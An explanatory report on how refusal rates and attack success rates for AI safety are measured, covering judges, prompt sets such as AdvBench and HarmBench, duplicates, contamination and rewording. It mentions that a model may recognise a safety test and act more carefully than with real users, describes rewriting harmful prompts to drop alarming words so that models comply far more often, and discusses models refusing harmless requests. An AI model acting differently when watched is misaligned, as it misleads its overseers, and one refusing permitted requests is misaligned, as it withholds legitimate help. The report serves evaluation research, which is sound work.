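# How reliable refusal-based AI safety scores are, and the gains they report

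## How a refusal score is produced and what it is meant to estimate

A refusal score is the percentage of prompts in a fixed set of harmful requests that a language model declines to answer. Companies train their models to refuse requests for help with things like fraud, weapons and malware. They and outside researchers use the score to check whether that training worked, to compare models, or to show that a new defence helps. *A Safety Report*, a comparison of recent models, ranks OpenAI's GPT-5.2 first with an average "safe rate" of 91.59% on standard benchmarks, followed closely by Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 88.06%. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them (79%) use a pass-or-fail percentage of this kind as their main or only metric.

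### From prompts to a percentage

To produce a score, an evaluator takes a list of harmful prompts, usually a few hundred, and sends each one to the model. A judge labels every reply as a refusal or as something else. "Judge" here means whatever does the labelling: a list of keywords, a classifier trained on labelled examples, a language model with written instructions, or a person. The evaluator then averages the labels. With n prompts, and rᵢ equal to 1 if the judge labels the reply to prompt i a refusal and 0 if it does not,

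refusal rate = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

Jailbreaks are rewordings or additions that get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Research on them usually reports the attack success rate (ASR) instead of the refusal rate. The ASR is the share of harmful prompts for which a judge classifies the model's reply as providing what was asked. It equals one minus the refusal rate only if every reply that is not a refusal counts as harmful, though many readers assume it always does.

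A refusal percentage depends on choices that readers cannot see from the number. The methods for judging replies, for example, differ widely. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, detects refusals by searching the first 20 characters of the output for strings such as "Sorry", "I cannot" and "as an AI". Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, used a small language model trained on 2,640 human-labelled pairs of prompts and replies. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, found that changing only the maximum length of a reply could shift the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30% under the keyword matching then in common use. Earlier papers had not used a standard maximum length, so their scores were not comparable.

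### Where the prompts come from

Most scores rest on a few public prompt sets, the oldest of which was created for attacks. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues released AdvBench, a set of 520 short instructions on subjects such as malware, fraud and weapons. With it they released a method for finding strings of text that make a model comply when an attacker appends them to a request. They judged replies by keyword matching. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of such sets, reports that chat models at the time refused the prompts alone almost every time. Many later studies still reused the prompts to test refusal.

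HarmBench followed in 2024 with 400 text "behaviours" and 110 more that involve images. Half of the 400 resemble AdvBench prompts; the rest ask for copyrighted text or come with a passage of context. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced StrongREJECT, a set of 313 prompts, and *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) introduced 440 prompts spread evenly over 44 topics. StrongREJECT includes only prompts that the latest models from the major providers already refused, so that any compliance in a jailbreak study can be attributed to the jailbreak. As a result, a model of that generation starts near 100% on the plain prompts, which leaves little room to show improvement.

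These prompt sets are old by the field's standards but still in use. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) tests models on the full AdvBench and StrongREJECT sets, along with 250 harmless requests from XSTest. However, two papers can each report a "HarmBench score" after testing their models on different prompts. *SAFETYEDIT* (2026) uses 191 HarmBench prompts, while *Safety for Whom?* (2026) lists 602. *SAFETYEDIT* also uses only 288 StrongREJECT prompts, having dropped those that came from AdvBench.

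### Refusal, harmlessness and safety

People who quote a refusal score often treat three claims as one: that the model refused, that its reply was harmless, and that the model is safe.

A reply that doesn't refuse can still be useless to an attacker. Souly and colleagues give the example of a jailbroken model's reply to a request for help with harassing schoolmates, which opens with a gloating remark about how fun and unusual the request is, then breaks the request's words into a list and ends. Two earlier automated graders scored this useless reply as a complete success. Souly and colleagues also tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4, achieved just by translating requests into Scots Gaelic. The original paper had printed a truncated reply that looked like the start of bomb-making instructions, but the full replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

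A keyword list can also count a fulfilled request as a refusal, for example when a user asks for a phishing email and the reply begins "I'm sorry, I cannot help with this" but then supplies one ready to send. Xie and colleagues count this reply as a fulfilment, because their rule considers only whether the reply contains substantial content that carries out the request, whatever disclaimers come first. Under the same rule, a reply that says "Sure, here is my response" and then offers nothing useful counts as a refusal.

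A model's refusal rate can be a poor guide to how often its replies are harmful. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to several GPT models, three times each, and scored refusal with keywords and harm with a separate group of language-model judges. GPT-6-Luna refused 46.0% of the time, but only 2.7% of its replies were harmful. Inferring the ASR from the refusal rate would have given 54%, twenty times the measured rate of harmful replies. Lee and colleagues then ran the model inside DrugAgent, software that makes a language model act as a research assistant for drug discovery. The refusal rate fell to 8.7%, and harmful replies stayed rare, at 1.3%. With the older GPT-5.2 in the same software, refusals fell from 98.7% to 18.7% and harmful replies rose from 1.3% to 50.0%. Refusals fell steeply for both models,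 but harmful replies increased only for GPT-5.2, and the refusal rates alone would not have revealed this difference.

An answer that is neither a refusal nor harmful is often just a failure to answer the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) includes an automated audit of 200 Chinese and Hindi answers that a judge had labelled non-harmful, all from four fairly small models. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals. In another 51.5%, the model had declined because of the language or had produced nothing usable. Such failures are poor evidence of safety, since they may disappear as models become more competent.

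A genuine refusal also doesn't show that the model is safe. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two prompts given to OpenAI's o3 model. One is a technical question about the current, wiring and battery needed to ignite a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, from 25 metres away. The other is a request for the same figures that opens with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". The model refused the blunt request but answered the technical question in full. A test using only blunt requests would have recorded a success, although anyone who worded the request more carefully could have got the information.

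OpenAI responded by training GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies a reply's helpfulness by its safety. An unsafe reply earns nothing, and a safe one earns more if it is useful, whether or not it contains a refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that likewise moves away from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. This approach can lower a model's refusal score. For example, if a model answers a question about car theft with a general overview of well-known methods, which OpenAI's revised policy permits, a judge that looks only for refusals will mark it down.

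An obvious remedy is to label refusal and harm separately. *Safety for Whom?* does this by using two judges on the same replies, one for unsafe content and one for refusal. UniSAFE splits its non-harmful results into refusals and safe answers. GPT-5 has a higher non-harmful rate than Gemini 2.5, but the split shows that most of GPT-5's non-harmful results are refusals.

### What the score estimates

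Separate labels still leave open what any of these percentages is a percentage of. Nobody cares about 400 particular prompts for their own sake. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat a score as an estimate of some quantity in the world, which statisticians call the estimand. They write about attack success rates, but the argument carries over to refusal rates. In their account an evaluator has to specify three things before the estimand has a definite value:

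- a goal distribution, meaning the population of harmful requests that the test prompts represent;
- a success criterion, meaning an exact rule for which replies count as undesirable;
- the conditions of the test, such as what an attacker knows and may do, how the model is set up, and how many tries each request gets.

When each request is tried once, the score is meant to estimate the probability α that a request drawn from the goal distribution gets an undesirable reply under those conditions. The evaluator never observes α, and so uses a list of prompts in place of the distribution and a judge in place of the criterion, either of which can be a poor substitute.

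Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. Calling the new treatment better is a claim about future patients, and the two percentages are only evidence for it. If the researchers had counted survival at two years for one group and at three years for the other, the comparison would have been invalid no matter how many patients were in the trial.

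Two scores are comparable only if they are meant to estimate the same quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues call this conceptual coherence, and also require that each score validly measure the quantity it is meant to estimate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, contains two measurements of disallowed content that estimate different quantities. One uses conversations chosen because existing models handled them badly, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. For the other, OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would violate its harassment policy. The two results can differ enormously without contradiction because they concern different populations of requests. The metric for the hard set is also "not_unsafe" (the output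 broke no policy), so comparing it with another company's refusal rate would be a mistake.

Yu and colleagues show how much the population can matter even within one test. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of prompts about hate and toxicity, which looks like nearly the same performance. They multiplied the share not refused by how common each kind of request is in a collection of real conversations. The result was about 1 unrefused request per 100,000 queries for self-harm and about 7 for hate. (The calculation treats every non-refusal as a failure, so these are better read as exposure than as harm.)

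Test conditions can matter even more. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, an automated attack that repeatedly rewords a request based on earlier replies succeeded on 2% of requests against GPT-5.5 alone, and on 60% when the same model ran inside either of two chemistry wrappers. The rule for counting tries can even reverse which setup looks safer. On one set of reworded prompts, GPT-5.6-Luna gave harmful replies 26.7% of the time by itself and 22.7% of the time inside a wrapper called STELLA. But the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply in three tries was 36% for the model by itself and 40% inside STELLA. OpenAI itself warns that readers should not generally compare scores in the GPT-5.6 card with those in earlier cards, because policies, graders and datasets change.

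### A worked case

Suppose a developer tests an old model and its successor on the same 400 harmful prompts, collecting one reply per prompt from each model, and adds 250 harmless prompts to check for excessive caution. This is a common test design, with invented numbers.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused (of 400) | 352 (88%) | 368 (92%) |
| Harmful prompts not refused | 48 (12%) | 32 (8%) |
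| Harmless prompts refused (of 250) | 10 (4%) | 20 (8%) |

The developer announces that the new model is safer, since its refusal rate has risen by 4 percentage points. If every non-refusal counts as harmful, the announcement could equally say that attack success has fallen by a third. Both statements rest on a net change of 16 replies, and there are many ways to get 16 replies without any change in safety:

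- Sixteen of the prompts are close variants of one request, and the new model happens to treat that request differently.
- The new model met the test prompts during training, or recognises the style of a safety test and is more careful there than it would be with a real user.
- Chance variation between replies favoured the new model. Fraser and colleagues ran one benchmark five times on the same model and saw enough spread to affect a researcher's conclusions.
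- The judge made mistakes. If each model really refused 360 prompts, a judge that missed eight of the old model's refusals and credited the new one with eight too many would produce the whole gain. That is a net error of 2% of the replies in each case.
- The 400 prompts are only a sample of the requests that matter, and another 400 might have shown no difference.
- The developer changed a setting between the two tests, such as the maximum length of a reply.
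- The extra refusals replaced answers that were already harmless, either because they were useless or because they kept to safe generalities.

Another possible explanation is that the new model became quicker to refuse anything that sounds dangerous, since it also refused twice as many harmless requests (last row of the table). Such caution is a weak guide to how a model handles harmful requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), which covers 21 models, reports a correlation of −0.032, practically zero, between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones.

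## How the choice of prompts changes the score

A prompt set is a sample of all the harmful requests that people might send. No list of those requests exists, so researchers can't draw from it at random as a pollster draws names from a list of voters. Instead, they write prompts themselves, have a language model write them, or borrow from earlier sets. Statisticians call this a convenience sample. The score depends on its mix of topics, wording and difficulty.

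### The mix of topics

Suppose the 400 harmful prompts in the worked example fall into two categories, 300 about computer crime and 100 about self-harm, with these invented results:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Computer crime refused (of 300) | 270 (90%) | 294 (98%) |
| Self-harm refused (of 100) | 82 (82%) | 74 (74%) |
| All 400 prompts | 352 (88%) | 368 (92%) |
| Same replies, categories weighted equally | 86% | 86% |
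| Same replies, self-harm weighted at three quarters | 84% | 80% |

The total is a weighted average. If w is the weight on computer crime,

refusal rate = w × (rate on computer crime) + (1 − w) × (rate on self-harm)

The new model is 8 points better on computer crime and 8 points worse on self-harm. If w is the share of the weight on computer crime and the rest is on self-harm, the overall gain is 8w − 8(1 − w), or 16w − 8 points. The same replies therefore produce a gain of 4 points when computer crime has three quarters of the weight, no gain when the weights are equal, and a loss of 4 points when it has one quarter.

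Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, grouped the prompts of five open safety sets by meaning and found six main categories of harm, which the sets cover very unevenly. GretelAI's set concentrates on privacy, for example, and WildGuardMix on self-harm. Typical prompt length also differs a lot between sets. Giving every topic the same number of prompts, as SORRY-Bench does with its 44 topics, doesn't stop the choice of prompts from affecting the score, because a rare topic then counts as much as a common one.

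Both models may score worse on self-harm in the table only because the self-harm prompts are harder. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that people who write prompt sets rarely try to match difficulty across categories, so one topic may get a beginner's test and another a graduate-level test. Comparing categories would make sense if the prompts in each came from real use, because the scores would then describe how often the model complies with the requests of each kind that people actually send.

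Many papers test on only part of a prompt set, which makes it harder to know the mix of prompts behind a score. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found that common jailbreak sets hold only 100 to 500 prompts, and that studies often cut them further, for example to 40, 50, 100 or 159. Some researchers do this to reduce computing costs, others to keep the harder prompts or drop bad ones. Often they don't document which prompts they kept. Anyone who wants a fair comparison must then rerun all the earlier methods on a new selection, which can take more computing time in total than the subsets saved.

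### Repeated prompts

A set can also contain fewer distinct requests than prompts. Golchin and Wetter (2026) measured this for AdvBench and HarmBench in *Intent Laundering*. They used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then computed a similarity score for every pair, with 1 as the maximum. A prompt is unique at a given threshold if its similarity to every other prompt in the set is below that threshold. For comparison, they did the same with random samples of the same size from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

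At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench prompts were near-identical to another prompt, and at 0.99, over 11% were almost exact copies. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the mathematics problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates, at 16% of its prompts for the 0.85 threshold, but this is still more than four times the 3.5% in its mathematics sample.

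The figures at 0.85 may overstate repetition. There is no agreed similarity score above which two prompts count as the same request, and AdvBench prompts are short instructions that often start with the same few words, which can raise the similarity of two quite different requests. Golchin and Wetter chose a language model that they expected to be less affected by this, but the shared wording probably still has some effect. The figures at 0.95 are more reliable evidence of repetition. For their own experiments, Golchin and Wetter used a threshold of 0.9 and kept one prompt from each group of duplicates, which left 207 of AdvBench's 520 prompts.

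Near-copies of a prompt give some requests more weight than others. In the worked example, suppose that 16 of the 400 prompts are variants of one request, which the old model always answers and the new one always refuses, and that the two models refuse equally many of the other 384. If the evaluator keeps only one of the 16 variants, 385 prompts remain. The old model refuses 352 of them (91.4%) and the new one 353 (91.7%). The gain falls from 4 points to 0.3 because it came from a change in how the model handles a single request. This problem can be especially large in small subsets, where one group of near-copies can make up much of the selection.

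Some evaluators now check for repeated prompts and report them. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, compares prompts by the short strings of characters they share. It counts 38 of its 200 questions about harmful or hazardous topics as redundant, all from a single source of questions about laboratory protocols, which leaves 162 effectively distinct questions. According to *FUSE*, such repeats don't bias the average, but they make its margin of error look too small. The average stays unbiased, however, only if the number of copies is unrelated to how a model responds to the request. If prompt writers tend to repeat the most notorious requests, which models have learned to refuse, the repeats will raise the refusal rate.

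### Alarming words

AdvBench and HarmBench also repeat certain words and phrases. Golchin and Wetter found that the most frequent include "steal", "commit identity theft" and "without getting caught". They argue that people with bad intentions rarely announce them so openly, and that models may be reacting to the words more than to the request. When they removed the openly alarming words but kept the intent, the mean attack success rate over ten models rose steeply on both sets. On AdvBench it went from 3.86% to 87.54%, and on HarmBench from 10.55% to 79.10%.

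The new wording also changed the models' ranking. OpenAI's GPT-4o was one of two models tied for the lowest ASR of the ten on the original HarmBench prompts, at 0.5%, but it had the highest on the rewritten prompts, at 89%.

How well this measures safety depends on whether the rewritten prompts still ask for the same thing. If rewriting turns a harmful request into a harmless one, answering it is not a safety failure. To try to guard against this, Golchin and Wetter gave the language model that judged the replies a description of the original harmful intent, and told it to rate a reply as safer if the rewritten prompt had lost that intent. A reply to a rewritten prompt counted as a success only if it was both unsafe and detailed enough to be of practical use. On 100 replies, the judge's labels matched the majority view of three human experts 90% of the time for safety and 94% for practicality.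 The experts agreed with one another less often (82% and 77%).

That is good evidence about the labels, but the experts rated only the replies and did not compare the rewritten prompts with the originals. GPT-5.1 both wrote the new prompts and judged the replies, so it may have been biased toward treating its own rewrites as faithful.

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used a judge to check whether reworded harmful requests kept their original intent. The judge found that 91.9% of paraphrases and 93.8% of translations did, but only 82.4% of indirect rewordings. Some of the indirect versions had become abstract questions.

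As a rough check, suppose that Golchin and Wetter's rewriting also lost the prompt's intent in 17.6% of cases, and that every such case was wrongly counted as a success. The attack success rate on HarmBench would fall from 79.1% to 61.5%, still almost six times the rate on the original prompts. Lost intent would have to be far more common than this to explain the whole increase.

Another study found a much smaller effect. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) replaced alarming words in harmful prompts that five of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models had refused. This lowered the refusal rate by 8 to 20 percentage points, with the smallest drop in the largest model. The share of replies that a safety classifier labeled harmful rose by at most 2.6 points in any model. Some models refused less often without giving much harmful help, so the drop in refusals again overstated the change in harm.

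The two studies' results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different models and prompts, and Golchin and Wetter changed more than single words. Together they suggest that alarming words raise refusal rates but account for only part of the large jump in ASR. Neither study measured how people with harmful aims phrase their requests, and some of those requests may well be as blunt as AdvBench's prompts. A score on blunt prompts is a reasonable estimate of how a model responds to blunt users, but it gives little information about how the model responds to careful ones.

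### Prompts that ask for nothing harmful

A test can also include "harmful" prompts that a model may properly answer. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 prompts written to break large AI companies' usage policies, with ten prompts for each of 16 kinds of violation. Without any jailbreak, the models in the original study complied with 31% to 52% of the prompts, and with 80% or more in some categories, such as adult content.

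Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the prompts behind this apparently serious failure could be answered without violating any reasonable reading of the policies. The adult category, for example, includes "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?" and a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work.

A review of the ten prompts on political activities compared each with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering would have been a clear violation for only one prompt. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Many of the prompts ask whether the model *can* do something, such as write persuasive scripts for a campaign, without giving the details it would need. When asked for a set of policy proposals for a candidate, Meta's Llama 3 only asked for more information. It refused the one prompt that was a clear violation.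 Yet the original study had reported its highest attack success rate, over 80%, for political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented this as a weakness in OpenAI's safeguards.

Which prompts a model should refuse is partly a matter of judgement, as the seven borderline cases show. Beyer and colleagues note that even AdvBench contains questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries. They recommend limiting jailbreak sets to content that most or all developers forbid, so that a test doesn't penalise a developer for behaviour it chose to allow.

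When a test set labels harmless prompts as harmful, a model scores higher for refusing them. If 20 of the 400 prompts in the worked example are harmless, a model that handles every prompt correctly refuses 380 and scores 95%, while a model that refuses everything scores 100%. The new model's 16 extra refusals could all be among those 20 prompts. Its score would then rise by 4 points, even though users would only lose some legitimate answers.

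### Small changes of wording

A model may refuse one wording of a prompt and answer another that means the same, even when the prompt is clearly harmful or clearly harmless. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) studied this for harmless requests in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* They took 2,000 prompts from existing sets, generated five rewordings of each, and filtered the results for similar meaning and low risk, leaving about 10,000 prompts. They sent these to several models and identified refusals by keywords.

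Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B had almost the same false refusal rate, 4.65% and 4.66%. For each refusal, Anonto and colleagues found the five most similar prompts that the same model had answered. They computed a "confusion" score for how differently the model processed the refused prompt and the answered ones. The score was based on the model's internal representations of the words and on how predictable the text was to the model. They classed 40.9% of Mistral's refusals as severe contradictions, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

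The hundredfold difference in severe cases comes from a modest difference in average scores. A refusal counts as severe if it scores at least 0.75. Mistral averaged 0.737 and Qwen 0.670, with a typical spread of less than 0.04 around each average, so Mistral's refusals reach the cutoff far more often. The score also rises when the wording of two prompts differs more, so a higher score may partly reflect prompts that were less close neighbours. The study shows that models with equal refusal rates can differ in where their refusals fall, but its percentages don't measure the probability that rewording a prompt flips a refusal.

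For harmful prompts, *Single Canonical Prompts* found that most types of rewording had no clear effect on average, or even made replies safer. But some prompts that drew a safe reply in their standard wording drew an unsafe one in at least one other form. Similar shares of harmless prompts went from answered to refused. When changes in opposite directions cancel out, the total number of refusals can stay steady even though different prompts are refused. An evaluator can detect this only by testing several wordings of each request.

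### Old prompts against new ones

Another way to measure how much a score depends on its prompts is to write new ones and test the models again. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) did this for 24 models. Its system has a language model write harmful requests based on documented incidents from a public database of harm involving AI and automation, then removes invalid requests and near-duplicates. Deniz and colleagues compared the resulting ranking with the rankings from nine fixed safety tests.

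The measure of agreement is Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones, and −1 for reversed ones.

| Fixed test | τ with fresh prompts |
|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-4 | 0.658 |
| WildGuard | 0.636 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 0.540 |
| Simple Safety | 0.448 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 0.398 |
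| LlamaGuard-2 | 0.366 |
| LlamaGuard-1 | 0.185 |
| OpenAI Moderation | −0.164 |
| Perspective API | −0.233 |
| Average score on the seven refusal tests | 0.670 |
| Average score on all nine tests | −0.016 |

The best fixed tests agree fairly well with the fresh prompts. A τ of 0.67 means about five in six pairs of models come out in the same order. LlamaGuard-1, at 0.185, is not much better than chance. The last two tests in the list look for harmful language in a model's output, whether or not it refused, so they measure something other than refusal. Averaging them with the refusal tests eliminated the agreement. Deniz and colleagues also checked ten of the models against HELM Safety, a separate public leaderboard, where HarmBench reached a τ of 0.644.

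The models' scores carried over from the fixed tests to the fresh prompts much less well than their ranking did. Five well-known models, including GPT-4o, Grok 4 and Gemini 3, scored at least 93% on the fixed tests but under 70% on the fresh prompts. Among Google's Gemma-3 models, the score on fresh prompts fell from 93.8% for the smallest to 85.5% for the largest. On the fixed tests, where most models scored above 90%, it fell by only about one point.

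The lower figures, though, come from prompts that Deniz and colleagues deliberately chose to be difficult and to divide the models. Such prompts are useful for ranking but don't represent what people ask, so the figures shouldn't be taken as the true refusal rates. How high the scores were also depended on the judge. A second judge ranked the models almost identically from the same replies, but its average safe rate was 96.0%, compared with 75.1% for the main judge. Training on the old test prompts may explain part of the gap between scores on fixed and fresh prompts, but this kind of comparison cannot separate that effect from the difference in difficulty.

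### Drawing a better sample

A better sample starts with a stated population of requests. "Harmful requests" is too vague, because a test of what ordinary users ask needs different prompts from a test of what a determined attacker would try. For ordinary users, Beyer and colleagues suggest searching collections of real conversations for people who sought harmful information. These collections contain real topics and wording, but they can't cover attackers who use other systems or who will change their approach later.

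The evaluator can then divide the population into strata (groups such as topics, languages or degrees of bluntness) and draw prompts from each. Rare but severe topics need more prompts than their share of traffic would give them, or there will be too few to estimate their refusal rates reliably. To correct for this oversampling, the evaluator can multiply each stratum's refusal rate by its share of the stated population and add the results to get the overall rate. If the evaluator also publishes the rate for each stratum, readers who care about a different population can apply their own weights.

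*AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, sampled its prompts more deliberately. MLCommons commissioned prompts from several suppliers and checked them for variety, realism and coverage of its list of hazards. Fifteen volunteers each judged the realism of 30 to 50 prompts, across four languages.

People should also check that the prompts are harmful. Deniz and colleagues had two annotators independently label 200 of their safety prompts as safe, unsafe or borderline, and the two agreed on 93.5% of them. Most of the disagreements concerned borderline requests, such as a phishing template supposedly for security training. Removing duplicates takes even less work, since software can do it in minutes, but the evaluator needs to report the method and the threshold. Several wordings of one request can stay in the set if they count as a single request.

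Finally, the evaluator should draw fresh prompts by the same procedure and see whether the result holds. Deniz and colleagues ran their whole system three times and got nearly the same ranking of models each time, with an average τ of about 0.93. To check whether a new model is safer than an old one, the evaluator has to test both on the fresh prompts. If the new model's score on those prompts were compared with the old model's published score, the difference could come from the prompts as well as the models.

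## Test prompts in training data and models that recognise a test

A model's refusal score can rise without any change in how the model treats real users. One possible cause is contamination, which means that the model's training data contain test prompts or close copies of them. The most widely used prompt sets have been public since 2023 or 2024, and a developer may have trained the new model on them, knowingly or not. Testing on fresh prompts avoids this problem, which a better sample of old prompts can't fix. A model may also recognise a test and refuse more often than it would with a real user.

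### How a model comes to fit the test

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals, and public test prompts are a convenient source of such requests. Test prompts also reach training data by accident. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how people copy new test sets into repositories, forums and derivative datasets soon after release, so developers who collect text from the web can't reliably exclude them. Even a set with restricted access can leak if a developer trains a model on the output of another model that was trained on the set.

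Safety datasets are often built from earlier ones. For example, *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) uses a test set of 330 harmful instructions drawn partly from earlier jailbreak benchmarks. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, turned 200 HarmBench prompts into more than 216,000 prompts in 60 languages. They used these only for testing but released them publicly with their training data, so a developer who trained on the whole release would be training on reworded HarmBench prompts.

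A developer can also fit a defence to a test without putting its prompts in the training data. Researchers usually try several versions of a defence, and if they keep the one with the best AdvBench score, that score will be too high. Some defences use test prompts in the method itself. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the link between a model's internal signals for harm and for refusal, and uses 300 AdvBench prompts to locate those signals. Even the other 220 prompts would be a weak test of such a defence, because so many AdvBench prompts are alike.

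Finally, a developer may write new training prompts in the same short, blunt style as the public sets. This can have the same effect on the score as contamination, though it isn't contamination in the strict sense.

### Why a refusal test differs from a mathematics test

Each question in a mathematics test has its own answer, so seeing one question helps a model little with another. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the gain from seeing the test questions themselves. One version of a small Qwen model trained on 15,000 clean examples and scored 42.5% on average. Another trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six complete tests, and scored 53.3%. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the second version solved only 40% of the problems, even though it had trained on them.

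In a refusal test, every harmful prompt has the same correct answer, so a model can score well by learning what test prompts look like, without memorising 400 responses. Training on some of the prompts can therefore raise the score on the rest.

Suppose the new model in the worked example was trained on 100 of the 400 prompts and refuses all 100. Its total of 368 refusals then includes 268 of the other 300 prompts (89.3%). If the old model refused 88% of each group, the gain on unseen prompts is 1.3 points instead of 4. Even 1.3 could be too high, because the unseen prompts resemble the ones in the training data.

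However, safety training is meant to teach models to refuse blunt requests for malware. The score is misleading only to the extent that the model relies on features more common in test prompts than in real harmful requests.

### Searching for copies

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) classifies contamination by the safeguard each kind defeats. The most familiar safeguard is an overlap search, which compares test prompts with the training data. A match is direct evidence of exposure, though it doesn't show how much the exposure changed the score. Finding no match is weaker evidence of no exposure, because an exact search misses reworded prompts.

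*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) pooled 1,973 prompts from five sets, including AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and removed those that appeared in more than one set. This removed only 27 prompts, even though many AdvBench prompts are near-copies of one another.

Outsiders can't run such a search unless the developer publishes the training data. Of the models that Neuwinger and colleagues tested, Apertus and Olmo have public training data. The developers of Qwen, Gemma, Llama and gpt-oss release the models but not the data.

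### Comparing public prompts with new ones

A second method, which needs no access to the training data, is to compare results on public and new prompts, as Deniz and colleagues did. Young (2025) did this for ten guardrail models in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. These filters label a prompt safe or unsafe before it reaches a chat model, so the results don't directly measure refusal by chat models.

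Young tested each filter once on each of 1,300 prompts from public sources and 145 new ones. Most of the new prompts placed a request in a professional setting, such as a security audit or academic research. All nine filters in the published comparison were less accurate on the new prompts, by between 6.5 and 57.2 percentage points. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts and the largest drop.

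Part of this drop comes from the mix of prompts. The counts in Young's tables imply that about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A filter that lets nearly everything through therefore scores much better on the public set. The last column below estimates accuracy on the harmful prompts alone, assuming that each filter handled the ten new harmless prompts as well as it handled harmless prompts overall.

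| Filter | All prompts, public → new | Harmful prompts only, public → new |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | 91% → 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% → 41.5% | 85% → 38% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 22% → 19% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% → 49.7% | 50% → 48% |

The drop nearly disappears for the last two filters but remains very large for the first two.

Contamination could explain those large drops, but so could harder prompts. Young wrote the new prompts to get past filters, and some are nearly harmless requests, such as a question about which household chemicals people should never mix or a customer's plea to return a purchase late because of a death in the family. The error figures for these categories mostly count letting such prompts through as a failure. Young acknowledges that the study cannot prove contamination and that different kinds of prompt could explain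 the gap. The study is good evidence that accuracy on public prompts can be a poor guide to accuracy on other prompts, but weak evidence that training on the test prompts is the reason.

An evaluator can separate the effect of exposure from that of difficulty by including a model finished before the public set came out. Suppose this older model refuses 88% of the public prompts and 80% of the new ones. If a later model refuses 92% and 84%, its improvement carries over to the new prompts. If it refuses 92% and 80%, the improvement appears only on prompts it may have seen. Even then, if the new prompts are subtler, the later model may just have become better at recognising blunt requests.

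### Rewording the test prompts

If a model has memorised the wording of test prompts, rewording them should make it refuse less often. The multilingual study by Neuwinger and colleagues allows a large test of this. They replaced the harmful terms in each prompt with blanks, translated the resulting template, wrote two paraphrases of it, and filled the blanks with various harmful terms. A language-model judge then labelled the replies.

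On HarmBench, the attack success rate (ASR) across 60 languages was up to 3.1 points lower on the paraphrases than on the main templates for six of seven models, and practically unchanged for the seventh. But when Neuwinger and colleagues compared the wordings separately for each prompt and language, the paraphrase had the higher ASR more often than the main template did for four models.

The main templates are themselves rewrites, so this comparison doesn't include the original wording that a model would have memorised. For English, Neuwinger and colleagues also tested the original prompts. The table shows the ASR on the originals and the English rewrites.

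| Model | HarmBench, original → rewritten | WildGuardMix, original → rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% → 0.3% | 0.0% → 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% → 0.2% | 0.4% → 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% → 6.0% | 0.8% → 1.6% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% → 0.2% | 2.8% → 4.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% → 8.0% | 6.7% → 11.9% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% → 6.8% | 4.3% → 6.3% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% → 5.3% | 3.2% → 4.3% |
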